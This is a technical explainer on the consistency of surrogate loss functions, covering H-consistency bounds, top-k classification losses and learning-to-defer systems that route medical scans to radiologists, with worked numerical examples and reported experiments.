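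In 2007 Ingo Steinwart extended this conversion between excesses to general pairs of losses. At a given input, his *calibration function* gives the smallest surrogate excess among all scores whose true excess is at least ε. If it is positive for every ε above zero, the surrogate is calibrated at that input. The definition doesn't depend on signs or on having only two labels, so it also applies to top-k and deferral losses.

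### What a restricted model can do

So far we have assumed that the model can assign any score to each input, which real models can't do. The consistency discussed so far, which Cortes and colleagues call Bayes-consistency, concerns the set of all measurable functions, in practice every function anyone could write down. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* (2025) stresses that Bayes-consistency provides no information about a typical set of models used for learning.

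A small example shows how badly things can go. Suppose every scan shows pneumonia and the score is f = w × x, where w is a single weight and x a single measurement. The measurement is 1 on 80% of scans and −10 on the other 20%. A positive w classifies the 80% correctly and a negative w only the 20%, so the lowest possible error for this model is 0.2.

The average hinge loss at w = 0 is 1. Raising w by 0.01 lowers the loss by 0.01 on 80% of scans and raises it by 0.1 on the rest, a net rise of 0.012. Training therefore pushes w below zero, to the minimum at w = −0.1, where the average loss is 0.88 and the error is 0.8. Even with unlimited data and perfect optimisation, training would reach the same minimum. Another convex calibrated loss would also push w below zero, because for any such loss φ the slope of the average loss at w = 0 is −1.2 × φ′(0), which is positive. An intercept would fix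 this model, but the hardness results for linear classifiers imply that, if P ≠ NP, models with intercepts fail on other data.

This is consistent with calibration. The hinge loss on each kind of scan is lowest at a positive score, but no single w gives both kinds a positive score.

### H-consistency bounds and the minimizability gap

In 2022 Awasthi, Mao, Mohri and Zhong introduced bounds that apply to a given set of models H. An *H-consistency bound* has the form

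true excess within H + true gap ≤ Γ(surrogate excess within H + surrogate gap)

The excess is now measured against the best model in H, not the best function of any kind. Γ is an increasing function with Γ(0) = 0. If H can produce any score at any single input, Γ(t) can be t for the hinge loss and √(2t) for the logistic loss.

Each gap is a *minimizability gap*, the lowest average loss that any one model in H achieves minus the lowest average loss possible if H could use a different model for each input. In the example above, the best single w has a hinge loss of 0.88, and a separate w for each kind of scan would bring the loss to 0, so the surrogate gap is 0.88. The true gap, calculated the same way from the zero-one loss, is 0.2 − 0 = 0.2.

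For the w that minimises the hinge loss, the bound becomes true excess + 0.2 ≤ 0 + 0.88, so the true excess is at most 0.68. Its actual value is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. The bound is correct but nearly useless because the hinge loss's gap of 0.88 is so large. Without the gaps, the bound would be 0.6 ≤ 0, which is false. *Fundamental Novel Consistency Theory* shows that, under general assumptions, any bound of this kind for an arbitrary set of models must include these gaps.

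*A Universal Growth Rate for Learning with Smooth Surrogate Losses* (2024) proves that the gap is zero when H contains every measurable function, and that it never exceeds the *approximation error*, the amount by which the best model in H falls short of the best measurable function. A network flexible enough to have almost no approximation error therefore has almost no gap, and the older theory describes it well.

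The gap can also be zero when the approximation error is large, and H-consistency bounds improve most on the older ones in this case. Suppose again that every scan shows pneumonia, but now the model can give each scan any score up to 1. It minimizes the logistic loss by scoring every scan 1, which gives a loss of 0.313. An unrestricted function could bring the loss arbitrarily close to zero, so the approximation error is 0.313. The gap is zero because the same model is best on every scan. For this model, the ψ-transform bound allows a true excess of about 0.75, while the H-consistency bound allows none, and the model in fact makes no mistakes. *Theoretically Grounded Loss Functions and Algorithms for Score-Based Multi-Class Abstention* (2023) also gives a binary example in which the gap is strictly smaller than the approximation error.

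### Smooth losses without the square root

The square root in the logistic and exponential guarantees comes from the curvature of these losses at zero. Near a tie, the conditional risk starts at φ(0), falls with a slope of size t|φ′(0)| and curves upward at a rate of φ″(0). A parabola with this slope and curvature has its minimum t²φ′(0)²/(2φ″(0)) below φ(0), which is t²/2 for both losses. The hinge loss is linear around zero, so its conditional risk keeps falling until f = 1, by a total of t.

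Smooth losses are easier to minimise, however. For convex problems, T steps of a gradient method can reduce the excess of a smooth loss to roughly 1/T, compared with 1/√T for the hinge loss. Ignoring constants, that is 0.0001 against 0.01 after 10,000 steps. But the smooth loss's bound on the true loss takes the square root of 0.0001, which is 0.01, so the two losses end up with similar guarantees.

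Mohri and Zhong (2026), in *Linear-Core Surrogates*, built convex losses that avoid this trade-off. A linear-core loss is a straight line with slope −1 for margins between −1 and 1, and it continues smoothly on both sides as a curve such as a rescaled logistic loss. Its Γ is linear, so a surrogate excess of 0.02 again guarantees a true excess of at most 0.02 when the gaps are zero. With the logistic version and η = 0.7, the best score is about 1.85, exactly 1 more than with the ordinary logistic loss. Cao and colleagues had already obtained linear rates from smooth losses in 2025, but according to Mohri and Zhong, those losses are defined only implicitly, through an optimisation problem, and their guarantees cover only the set of all measurable functions.

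Mohri and Zhong attribute the square root to "vanishing curvature" near the origin, which is backwards. At zero, the logistic loss has a curvature of 1/4 and the exponential loss has a curvature of 1, while Mohri and Zhong's loss has none. Bartlett and colleagues showed in 2006 that a flatter loss gives a better bound. The mistake doesn't affect the proofs.

Mohri and Zhong also tested their loss on CIFAR-10, a standard set of images in ten categories, after corrupting some of the labels, and it beat cross-entropy by 2.6%. But the linear guarantee still contains the minimizability gaps. A linear-core loss has a slope of −1 at zero, and on the scans with measurements of 1 and −10, minimizing it would also give a negative weight and get 80% of them wrong.

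## Top-k classification: convex losses that fail and one that works

A model needs only one score to choose between two labels. In top-k classification, it scores each of n labels and predicts a set of k labels. The *top-k error*, also called the top-k classification loss, is 1 if the set misses the true label and 0 otherwise. If the labels have probabilities p_1, ..., p_n at some input, the conditional risk of a set is one minus its total probability, so the best set contains the k most probable labels. Researchers studied this problem before top-k deferral.

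### Ties at the border

Ties make it hard to define which scores are optimal. Maksim Lapin, Matthias Hein and Bernt Schiele, who developed many of the early top-k losses, wrote in 2016 and again in 2018 that scores are optimal exactly when every label whose score is at least the k-th highest also has a probability that is at least the k-th highest.

Yang and Koyejo found a counterexample with three labels and k = 2. Let the probabilities be η = (1, 0, 0) and the scores be s = (0, 1, 1). The second-highest score is 1, and only labels 2 and 3 score that high. The second-highest probability is 0, and every label has at least that probability. The condition therefore holds, but the model picks labels 2 and 3 and is always wrong.

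They replaced the condition with a stricter one. Scores are *top-k preserving* if:

- every label whose probability is above the (k+1)-th highest probability has a score above the (k+1)-th highest score
- every label whose probability is below the k-th highest probability has a score below the k-th highest score

The first rule covers labels that must be in the set, and the second covers labels that must stay out. Labels tied at the border may be in or out. In the counterexample, label 1 must score above the third-highest score, which is 0, but it doesn't. The scores (1, 0, 0) satisfy both rules, because either label 2 or label 3 can take second place. All-zero scores satisfy them only if every label is equally likely.

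Yang and Koyejo prove that scores are optimal under every tie-breaking rule if and only if they are top-k preserving at almost every input. A surrogate is *top-k calibrated* if, for all probabilities, the lowest conditional risk among scores that are not top-k preserving is strictly higher than the lowest among all scores. For nonnegative losses, top-k calibration again implies consistency.

### Hinge losses for k labels

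In 2001 Crammer and Singer extended the hinge loss to many labels. Their loss is zero only if the true label outscores every other label by at least 1:

max(0, 1 + highest other score − true label's score)

In 2015 Lapin, Hein and Schiele adapted the multiclass hinge loss to k guesses by replacing the highest other score with the k-th highest. The change is sensible, but it makes the loss non-convex. For example, the second-highest number is 0 in both (1, 0) and (0, 1), but it is 0.5 at their midpoint, (0.5, 0.5), where a convex function could be at most 0.

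The average of the k highest numbers is convex, and it is never below the k-th highest. Lapin and his co-authors therefore used averages to build two convex upper bounds on their loss. Yang and Koyejo added a third, tighter one:

max(0, 1 + average of the k highest other scores − true label's score)

The two older versions differ in that they include the true label among the labels they average, and one of them also cuts off negative terms before averaging instead of after.

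### Eleven possible findings

None of the three convex losses is top-k calibrated. Yang and Koyejo's example has k = 2 and 11 labels, which could be the possible findings on a scan. Two findings have a probability of 1/8 each, and the other nine have a probability of 1/12 each. The two likelier findings are the best pair and include the right answer 25% of the time.

Start with all scores at zero, where each loss is 1 whatever the finding is. Now raise the scores of the two likelier findings to c, for some c between 0 and 1. If the true finding is one of those two, the loss falls only to 1 − c/2, because the other one's score counts against it. If the true finding is one of the other nine, the loss rises to 1 + c. The average is

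¼ (1 − c/2) + ¾ (1 + c) = 1 + 5c/8

Moving towards the right answer therefore makes the loss worse. Yang and Koyejo prove that no scores do better than all zeros here, for any of the three losses. The same is true whenever the labels outside the k most probable have a total probability above k/(k+1).

For the third loss, all-zero scores are optimal exactly when no label has probability above 1/(k+1), which is 1/3 for k = 2 and 1/6 for k = 5. This is because raising the scores of m labels together by a small amount lowers the loss only if their average probability is above 1/(k+1). All-zero scores don't rank the labels, so the loss fails on inputs without a clear favourite, where several guesses are most useful.

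The non-convex loss from 2015 does a little better but still fails. If the best k labels score 1 and the rest score 0, the loss is 0 when the true label is among the k and 2 when it isn't. If only the best k − 1 labels score 1, the loss is 0 when the true label is among them and 1 when it isn't. The second option has a lower average loss whenever the k-th label is less likely than all the labels outside the top k combined. In the 11-label example, the average loss is 1.5 for the first option and 0.875 for the second. Minimizing the loss therefore identifies only one of the two likelier findings, and all the other labels tie for second place.

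A trained model might still score the right labels very slightly higher, so Yang and Koyejo tested this on 68 identical inputs. Two labels occurred 10 times each and six occurred 8 times each. They trained a small network 100 times with each loss. Predicting both common labels is right 29.4% of the time, and predicting one common and one rarer label is right 26.5% of the time. The three convex losses averaged 25.2%, 25.0% and 24.7%, about the same as picking two labels at random (25%). The 2015 loss averaged 26.7%.

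### A hinge that works, and a conjecture

Yang and Koyejo's own remedy changes one term:

max(0, 1 + (k+1)-th highest score overall − true label's score)

With scores of 1 for the two most likely findings and 0 for the rest, this loss is 0 if the finding is one of the two and 1 otherwise. Its average is 0.75, the lowest possible top-2 error, while all-zero scores give an average of 1. They prove that the loss is top-k calibrated, and in the 68-input experiment, training with it identified both common labels in every trial.

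This loss isn't convex. With two labels and k = 1, it equals 1 when the true label's score trails or ties the other's, equals 0 when the true label leads by at least 1, and falls linearly in between. Cortes and colleagues dismiss such losses because nobody can optimise them efficiently. No efficient method is guaranteed to work, but gradient descent did well enough on Yang and Koyejo's small problems.

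Yang and Koyejo conjectured that no convex, piecewise-linear loss is top-k calibrated. Finocchiaro, Frongillo and colleagues (2022), in *Consistent Polyhedral Surrogates for Top-k Classification and Variants*, disproved this by constructing one. For scores u and true label y, their loss is

L(u, y) = max over all probability vectors p of [average score under p + lowest top-k error under p] − u_y

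The loss is convex because, for each fixed p, the bracket is linear in the scores, and a maximum of linear functions is convex. Suppose the true label probabilities are p*. The maximum is at least the value of the bracket at p*, so the expected loss is at least the lowest top-k error under p*. Scores of 1 for the k most probable labels and 0 for the others reach that minimum, because the loss then equals the top-k error. In the 11-label example, the expected loss is 0.75 at those scores and 9/11, or about 0.82, when all scores are zero. Finocchiaro and colleagues also prove that no near-minimiser leads to the wrong set, which is harder to show.

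The maximum can be computed by comparing a few averages of the highest scores. Earlier work by some of the same researchers showed that every loss with finitely many predictions and outcomes, not just top-k loss, has a consistent surrogate of this kind.

Consistency didn't always help in practice. Finocchiaro and colleagues tested a linear model with five labels and k = 3, on data generated around one set of probabilities at which the older convex hinges fail. The new loss gave a clearly lower top-3 error than the inconsistent losses when most inputs had probabilities close to that set, but it did worse than they did when the probabilities varied widely from input to input, possibly because its gradients are shallow.

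They also worked out which problem each older hinge solves. Yang and Koyejo's convex hinge is consistent for a problem in which the model may predict any set of up to k labels. The penalty is 0 if the set contains the true label and (k+1)/(k+1 − size of the set) if it doesn't. With k = 2, the penalty for a miss is 1 for the empty set, 1.5 for one label and 3 for two. The all-zero scores in the 11-label example correspond to the empty set, which is the optimal prediction for that problem. This loss could suit a search engine with ten slots when showing seven good results is better than filling all ten.

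### Why cross-entropy works for every k

Cross-entropy avoids these problems and does not depend on k. At a given input, its conditional risk is −Σ p_j log q_j, where p_j is label j's probability and q_j is its softmax share. This is lowest when every q_j equals p_j, so the best scores are s_j = log p_j plus any constant. In the 11-label example, the two more probable findings score −2.08 and the others −2.48. Because the logarithm is increasing, the scores rank the labels by probability, so for every k the k highest scores belong to the k most probable labels.

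The drawback is that the model has to learn all n probabilities, which is more than it needs to choose the top k. Finocchiaro and colleagues note that this is the usual argument for piecewise-linear losses, which can let a model learn the top-k set without learning the probabilities.

Other smooth losses, such as the comp-sum losses (the softmax-based family that includes cross-entropy), distort the probabilities but keep their order. The last column of the table gives the smallest surrogate excess at which the second and third labels tie, so a model with that much excess may select the wrong pair.

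| Loss | Best share of label j is proportional to | Best shares for p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | Surrogate excess at a tie for second place |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | p_j | 0.50, 0.30, 0.20 | 0.010 |
| Sum-exponential | √p_j | 0.42, 0.32, 0.26 | 0.017 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.5 | p_j² | 0.66, 0.24, 0.11 | 0.0081 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.9 | p_j¹⁰ | 0.994, 0.006, 0.0001 | 0.00023 |
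| Mean absolute error | (everything on the top label) | 1, 0, 0 | 0 |

For generalized cross-entropy, which has a parameter q between 0 and 1, the best share for label j is proportional to p_j to the power 1/(1 − q). As q approaches 1, nearly all the weight goes to the top label, so ranking the second label correctly takes very precise training. Mean absolute error is the limiting case, q = 1.

Sparsemax and entmax are alternatives to the softmax that can give low-scoring labels a probability of exactly zero. *Is Softmax Loss all you need?* (Pu, Lian and Chen, 2026) shows that their losses are still top-k calibrated. But a wrong label with zero probability also gets zero gradient, which slows training.

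Smoothness and convexity do not guarantee calibration for every k, though. Yang and Koyejo constructed a loss that is convex, differentiable and symmetric between labels, but calibrated only for k = 1. For label probabilities of 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.9, gradient descent on this loss gives the last label a score of 0.47 and the others scores near 0.0114, in reverse order of their probabilities. With k = 2, the model would therefore select the most likely label and the least likely one. However, a loss of this type that is calibrated for some k below n is also calibrated for every smaller k.

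### How far off can the top-k error be?

Cortes and colleagues' Theorem 5 gives an H-consistency bound for the comp-sum losses. If the minimizability gaps are zero, it has the form

true top-k excess ≤ k × ψ⁻¹(surrogate excess)

For cross-entropy and the sum-exponential loss, ψ is the same function as for the two-label logistic and exponential losses, respectively. When the surrogate excess ε is small, the bound is about k√(2ε).

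In the proof, the top-k excess is written as a sum of k differences. The i-th difference is the probability of the i-th most likely label minus that of the i-th highest-scoring label. Comparing the model with one in which these two labels have swapped shares, up to an adjustment, shows that ψ of the difference is at most the surrogate excess. Adding up the k inequalities produces the factor k.

The factor makes the bound weak. With a surrogate excess of 0.02 and k = 5, the bound allows a top-5 excess of about 1.0, which is no guarantee.

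For cross-entropy, a short argument removes the factor. The model selects the labels with the highest shares, so their total share is at least that of the best set. So the probability it loses by selecting the wrong set is at most the sum, over all labels, of the distance between share and probability. Pinsker's inequality bounds that sum by √(2ε), where ε is the surrogate excess. A surrogate excess of 0.02 therefore guarantees a top-k excess of at most 0.2 for every k.

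### The case that fails: mean absolute error

Theorem 5 in Cortes and colleagues' July 2024 preprint also covers mean absolute error, which is one minus the softmax probability of the true label. The stated bound for this loss, k × n × surrogate excess, is false for k = 2.

Suppose the three labels have probabilities p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) at every input, k = 2, and the model's scores are (T, 0, 1) with T > 0. The model selects labels 1 and 3 and misses the true label 30% of the time. The best pair, labels 1 and 2, misses it 20% of the time, so the top-2 excess is 0.1 for every such T. The conditional risk of mean absolute error is 1 − (0.5 q_1 + 0.3 q_2 + 0.2 q_3), where the q_j are again the softmax shares. Its infimum is 0.5, so the surrogate excess is 1.015/(e^T + 3.718).

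| T | Surrogate excess | Bound (6 × surrogate excess) | Actual top-2 excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.091 | 0.55 | 0.1 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.040 | 0.1 |
| 10 | 0.000046 | 0.00028 | 0.1 |

As T grows, the surrogate excess goes to zero while the top-2 excess stays the same. The model can be unrestricted here, so no minimizability gap can make the inequality hold, whatever its constant. Mean absolute error is therefore not consistent for k = 2.

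This happens because the loss's conditional risk is linear in the shares, so the best model gives the most probable label a share of 1. The order of the other labels then doesn't affect the loss, which is harmless when k = 1.

The faulty step in the proof is easiest to see in *Top-k Classification and Cardinality-Aware Prediction* (Mao, Mohri and Zhong, 2024), an earlier paper by three of the same researchers. The proof assumes that the label ranked i-th has a softmax share of at least 1/n. This is always true for the top-ranked label but can fail for the others. At T = 5, the second-ranked label has a share of 0.018, far below 1/n = 1/3.

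The proof for generalized cross-entropy relies on the same step. The loss is still top-k calibrated, because the shares that minimize it preserve the ranking, but the stated bound can be wrong. With q = 0.9 and the same p, suppose the model ranks label 3 slightly above label 2. The surrogate excess can then be as low as 0.00023. By the theorem, the top-2 excess should be at most 0.022, but it is 0.1.

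Another of Cortes and colleagues' bounds fails for a similar reason. The *constrained hinge loss* requires the scores to add up to zero and sums max(0, 1 + score) over all the wrong labels. For p = (0.5, 0.3, 0.2), the scores (2, −1, −1) minimise it, with labels 2 and 3 tied. Under the paper's tie-breaking rule, which prefers the higher index, the model selects labels 1 and 3. The top-2 excess is then 0.1, but the theorem bounds it by k times the surrogate excess, which is 0. This loss is convex, so the failure is not caused by the curvature of mean absolute error.

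The results for cross-entropy and the sum-exponential loss don't depend on the faulty step.

### Cross-entropy with a linear model

The calibration of cross-entropy assumes that the model can give any scores to any input. Yang and Koyejo studied linear models on data that some linear model fits with zero top-k error. For k = 1, cross-entropy finds such a model, because when the true label always has the highest score, multiplying all the scores by a large number pushes the loss towards zero. For k = 2, the true label may be in second place, and then the same multiplication increases the loss. They prove that cross-entropy can then fail to find a model with zero top-k error, while their calibrated hinge and the non-convex 2015 hinge always find one.

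For example, suppose a single measurement x is 1 on half of the scans and −1 on the other half, and label j's score is w_j × x. When x = 1, the true label is 2 on 90% of scans and 1 on the rest. When x = −1, it is 3 on 90% of scans and 2 on the rest. The weights (1, 0, −1) rank the labels 1, 2, 3 when x = 1 and 3, 2, 1 when x = −1, so the true label is always in the top two.

Cross-entropy is minimized at weights of about (2.5, 4.1, 0). Label 2 is so common at x = 1 that minimizing the loss raises its weight above label 1's. Because the model is linear, label 2 then has the lowest score at x = −1, where the model selects labels 3 and 1. The model misses the true label on 10% of those scans, or 5% of all scans, and more data wouldn't help.

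Cortes and colleagues point out that all the comp-sum losses fail on Yang and Koyejo's example. The example doesn't contradict their bound for cross-entropy, because the minimizability gap is positive for such data.

Yang and Koyejo also ran synthetic experiments with k = 5 and points scattered around centres, and averaged the results over 10 trials. The first experiment used a linear model and spread each label over five centres, so the labels overlapped. The second split the points around each centre among five labels that no model could tell apart.

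| Loss | Top-5 accuracy, overlapping labels, 50 centres | Top-5 accuracy, separate groups of five labels, 50 centres |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 0.755 | 0.914 |
| 2015 hinge (non-convex) | 0.869 | 0.720 |
| Yang and Koyejo's convex hinge | 0.740 | 0.812 |
| Yang and Koyejo's calibrated hinge (non-convex) | 0.880 | 0.801 |

On the overlapping labels, cross-entropy scored more than ten points below both non-convex hinges, as the theory suggests it might. It still had the best top-1 accuracy, 0.267 against 0.149 for the calibrated hinge. On the separate groups, cross-entropy was clearly better, and with 100 centres its lead over the calibrated hinge grew to 0.888 against 0.695. These are toy datasets, but the results suggest that the calibrated hinge is worth trying when the model is simple and only the top-k error matters.

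### Losses with no convenient convex surrogate

Top-k classification is easier than some ranking problems in one respect, because a convex surrogate can be calibrated for it using only one score per label. This isn't possible for some measures of ranking quality. *Average precision* is computed by finding, for each relevant item in a ranked list, the fraction of items from the top through that item that are relevant, and then averaging these fractions. *Reciprocal rank* is one divided by the position of the first relevant item. In 2012 Calauzènes, Usunier and Gallinari proved that no convex function of the scores is calibrated for average precision or for expected reciprocal rank, a variant of reciprocal rank that models where a user stops reading.

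The difficulty arises when several items can be relevant at once. If exactly one label is right, average precision is one divided by that label's rank, and cross-entropy learns the best ranking. Some ranking measures also avoid the difficulty. *NDCG-Consistent Softmax Approximation with Accelerated Convergence* (Pu, Lian and colleagues, 2025) reports that the softmax loss is also consistent for discounted cumulative gain, which gives less credit to relevant items lower down the list.

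A model can get around such obstacles by producing more outputs than there are items. It could even estimate the probability of every possible outcome. For some losses, a convex calibrated surrogate needs a great many outputs. An example is the F1 score, which compares a predicted set of tags with the true set. It is twice the number of shared tags divided by the combined size of the two sets. If the true tags are "park" and "pond" and the prediction is "park", "tree" and "dog", the score is 2/5.

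Zhang (2026), in *Exact Rank and Convex Calibration Dimension Lower Bounds*, proves that with s possible tags, s² − s + 1 outputs are enough for this loss, and that for s of 12 or more, no convex calibrated surrogate can have fewer than 2s²/9. For 100 tags, the exact form of the lower bound, which is somewhat stronger, requires at least 3,819 outputs, and 9,901 are enough. Top-k classification with 100 labels needs only 100 outputs.

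## Choosing a single option: predict or defer to one expert

When k is 1, the system selects one entity and its loss is that entity's cost. With one expert and one-stage training, the model scores the n labels and one extra option, "defer". The cost is 0 for a right label, 1 for a wrong label, and μ for deferring, where μ is the expert's cost on that example. Mozannar and Sontag set out to minimise this loss in 2020. Cross-entropy was a natural starting point, since it trains a model to rank labels by probability. But "defer" is never the true label, so its target was not obvious.

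### Deferral as an extra label

Their solution weights every option by how much it saves compared with the most expensive one. Suppose for now that the expert's cost lies between 0 and 1. The true label then saves 1, a wrong label saves nothing, and deferring saves 1 − μ. Multiplying each saving by minus the logarithm of that option's softmax share q, and adding up, gives the surrogate:

loss = −log q_y − (1 − μ) log q_defer

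Here y is the true label. If the expert charges no fee, the second term has full weight when she is right and is zero when she is wrong.

At a fixed input, let p_y be the probability of label y, and let w be one minus the expert's expected cost. The conditional risk is −Σ p_y log q_y − w log q_defer, where q is the model's predicted distribution over the labels and "defer". The weights sum to 1 + w, so this is 1 + w times a cross-entropy whose target is p_y/(1 + w) for label y and w/(1 + w) for "defer". Cross-entropy is lowest when q equals the target, so "defer" gets the highest score exactly when w exceeds the largest p_y. This rule is Bayes-optimal because deferring has an expected cost of 1 − w and predicting the best label has one of 1 − max p_y.

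Suppose a scan has three possible findings: pneumonia (probability 0.6), fluid (0.3) and nothing wrong (0.1). The radiologist has read the patient's notes, gets scans like this right 80% of the time and charges no fee. Dividing the weights 0.6, 0.3, 0.1 and 0.8 by their sum, 1.8, gives the best shares: 0.33, 0.17, 0.06 and 0.44. The radiologist's share is the largest, so the system defers.

If a mistake has loss 1 and deferring adds a fee β, deferring to a wrong expert has loss 1 + β, more than predicting a wrong label. Her weight of 1 − μ would then be −β, and the model could lower the training loss without limit by shrinking the share of "defer". So on the examples she gets wrong, savings must be measured from 1 + β: the true label saves 1 + β, every wrong label saves β, and deferring saves nothing. If a is her chance of being right, the average weight of label y is p_y + β(1 − a), and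 the average weight of "defer" is (1 − β)a. The weight of "defer" is larger exactly when a − β > p_y, so the system defers when the expert's chance of being right, minus the fee, exceeds the top label's probability.

| Fee | Share of pneumonia | Share of fluid | Share of nothing wrong | Share of "defer" | Expected cost of answering | Expected cost of deferring |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.33 | 0.17 | 0.06 | 0.44 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
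| 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.07 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.30 |
| 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.09 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 0.45 |

*Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts* (Dang, Montreuil and colleagues, 2026) avoids the negative weight by dividing the expert's cost by 1 + β and leaving the cost of a wrong label at 1. This keeps every cost between 0 and 1, but it changes the problem, because the system now defers when a/(1 + β) exceeds the top probability. With a fee of 0.25 that ratio is 0.64, so the system sends the scan to the radiologist at an expected cost of 0.45, although answering would have cost 0.40.

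### Chow's rule as the fixed-cost case

Chow's reject option has a fixed loss λ for declining, so it is the case where μ equals λ on every example. Then w = 1 − λ, and the surrogate's best scores rank "decline" first exactly when every label's probability is below 1 − λ. For the scan above, the system declines when λ = 0.3, because 0.6 is below the threshold of 0.7, and answers when λ = 0.5, because the threshold drops to 0.5.

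When the cost is fixed, there is little need for any of this, because an ordinary classifier already supplies the top probability that Chow's rule needs. A similar method works for a real expert. Train one model to classify and another to predict whether the expert will be right, then defer when the second is more confident than the first. Mozannar and Sontag used this as their baseline. On CIFAR-10, with simulated experts who knew only some of the ten categories, their surrogate beat it by about one percentage point on average. The gap was much larger when data was scarce, with the surrogate reaching 70.1% and the baseline 62.3% on 2,000 training images. They attribute this to training one network instead of two. On a hate speech detection task, the two methods performed about equally well.

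### How good does the model think the expert is?

A doctor who receives a deferred case may want to know her estimated chance of getting it right. The surrogate's minimiser provides this estimate. When there is no fee for deferring, the minimiser gives "defer" a share of a/(1 + a), where a is the probability that she is right. Dividing that share by one minus itself gives a. In the example, 0.44/0.56 is about 0.8.

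A softmax share can be anything between 0 and 1, but a/(1 + a) never exceeds one half. If an overconfident network gives "defer" a share of 0.6, the estimated accuracy is 150%. Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained the softmax surrogate on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was better at half the categories, and 39.4% of the test images got an estimate above 100%. Capping the estimates at 100% still left an average gap of 7.58 percentage points between estimated and actual accuracy. Near a share of one half, an error of 0.01 in the share becomes an error of about 0.04 in the estimate.

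This is a failure of probability calibration. The surrogate remains consistent, because the decision depends only on which score is highest.

Verma and Nalisnick replaced the softmax with a separate yes/no question for each option. They applied a logistic loss to each label's score for the question "is this the true label?" and to the "defer" score for the question "is the expert right?". The best score for each question is the log-odds log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability that the answer is yes. On the example scan these scores are 0.41, −0.85, −2.20 and 1.39. Log-odds rise with probability, so the highest score again marks the Bayes-optimal choice, and converting the "defer" score back to a probability gives 0.8 directly. This *one-vs-all* surrogate cut the calibration gap on CIFAR-10 to 3.01 points. Its weakness is that the estimated probabilities of the n labels need not add up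 to one.

It looked as if the softmax was to blame. Cao, Mozannar and colleagues (2023), in *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer*, proved that the cause is symmetry. If a loss treats "defer" as just another label, so that swapping any two options merely swaps their roles, its estimate of the expert's accuracy has no upper limit, with or without a softmax. Their repair uses a softmax over the n labels alone and a different formula for the expert:

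estimated accuracy = e^(defer score) / (e^(defer score) + sum of e^(score) over all labels except the top one)

The result always lies between 0 and 1, and it exceeds the top label's probability exactly when "defer" has the highest score. If the example is scaled so that the three labels contribute 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, an accuracy of 0.8 requires "defer" to contribute 1.6, since 1.6/(1.6 + 0.3 + 0.1) = 0.8. This is well above the top label's 0.6. An accuracy of 0.6 requires "defer" to contribute 0.6, which ties with the top label.

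Cao and colleagues compared the losses on CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories. The table gives their results for a simulated expert who is right 94% of the time on 60 of the categories and guesses on the rest.

| Loss | System error | Share answered by the classifier | Calibration gap for the expert | System error if at most 10% of images may go to the expert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax (2020) | 18.7% | 40.3% | 11.1 points | 59.4% |
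| One-vs-all (2022) | 19.6% | 70.4% | 7.3 points | 31.9% |
| Asymmetric softmax (2023) | 19.3% | 84.7% | 6.0 points | 22.9% |

The system errors are too close to distinguish the methods, but the last column does. The softmax surrogate produced a system that deferred to the expert on most images, and its classifier did poorly on the deferred images it had to take back. This matters for a hospital that cannot predict how many radiologists will be on duty.

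### Several experts, one choice

In 2023 Verma and co-authors extended the softmax and one-vs-all surrogates to several experts, and Mao and colleagues generalised them to a broad family of losses. The model gives each expert j a score of her own, and the surrogate adds one term per expert:

loss = −log q_y − Σ (1 − μ_j) log q_j

The earlier derivation also applies here, so the best shares are proportional to p_y for the labels and to one minus the expected cost for the experts. The option with the lowest expected cost therefore gets the highest score.

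Two-stage training drops the labels because the predictor is fixed and counts as one more entity. In *Optimized Deferral for Imbalanced Settings*, Cortes, Mao and colleagues (2026) show how to rewrite the loss as weighted classification. Choosing entity j incurs a loss of μ_j, which equals the sum of 1 − μ_i over every entity i not chosen, up to a constant that does not depend on the scores. Replacing each "not chosen" indicator with the cross-entropy term −log q_i gives the surrogate Σ (1 − μ_i)(−log q_i).

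Those weights go negative if a cost exceeds 1. Cortes and colleagues also derive a version whose weight is the total cost M minus the entity's own cost, which is never negative. In the hospital example, the expected costs of the predictor and radiologists A, B and C were 0.30, 0.22, 0.35 and 0.27, so M averages 1.14 and the weights are 0.84, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.87. The best shares are then 0.25, 0.27, 0.23 and 0.25. Radiologist A has the lowest expected cost and correctly gets the largest share, but only by a small margin. With a single expert, the total-cost version weights the penalty for leaning towards the expert by the expert's cost, and the penalty for leaning towards the predictor by the predictor's cost.

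### Why fees and extra experts hurt the classifier

Consistency only requires the right option to have the highest score when the surrogate loss is minimized, even if its lead is small. A network that learns from limited data can easily miss a small lead.

Narasimhan and colleagues found the problem with fees in *Post-hoc estimators for learning to defer to an expert*. On the examples an expert gets wrong, a fee of β adds a weight of β to every label. Suppose the true label of a photograph is certain, the fee is 0.1, and the expert always misreads photographs like it. With 100 labels, the true one has a weight of 1.1 and the other 99 have 0.1 each, for a total of 11. The true label's target share is therefore only 0.10, and each of the others has a share of 0.009. With 1,000 labels, the gap between the true label's share and a wrong label's share shrinks to about 0.01.

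To see the effect, they trained a small network on CIFAR-100 with a larger network as the expert and raised the fee from 0 to 1. As the fee rose, the small network's accuracy dropped markedly, even on its training images, and its predictions became steadily more even across the labels. The drop in training accuracy indicates underfitting.

Adding experts can have the same effect without any fee, because each expert adds her chance of being right to the total weight. With one expert who is right 80% of the time, a label that is certain has a target share of 0.56 and the expert has 0.44. With 20 such experts, the label's share falls to 0.059 and each expert's to 0.047.

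Liu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *When More Experts Hurt*, tested this on ImageNet, a large set of photographs, with simulated experts who each specialised in a few breeds of dog. A perfect system can only gain from an extra expert, because it can always ignore her. The trained ones got worse:

| Loss | System error with 4 experts | System error with 20 experts |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax | 42.7% | 48.0% |
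| One-vs-all | 45.8% | 66.6% |
| PiCCE with softmax | 42.1% | 41.3% |
| PiCCE with one-vs-all | 42.4% | 42.3% |

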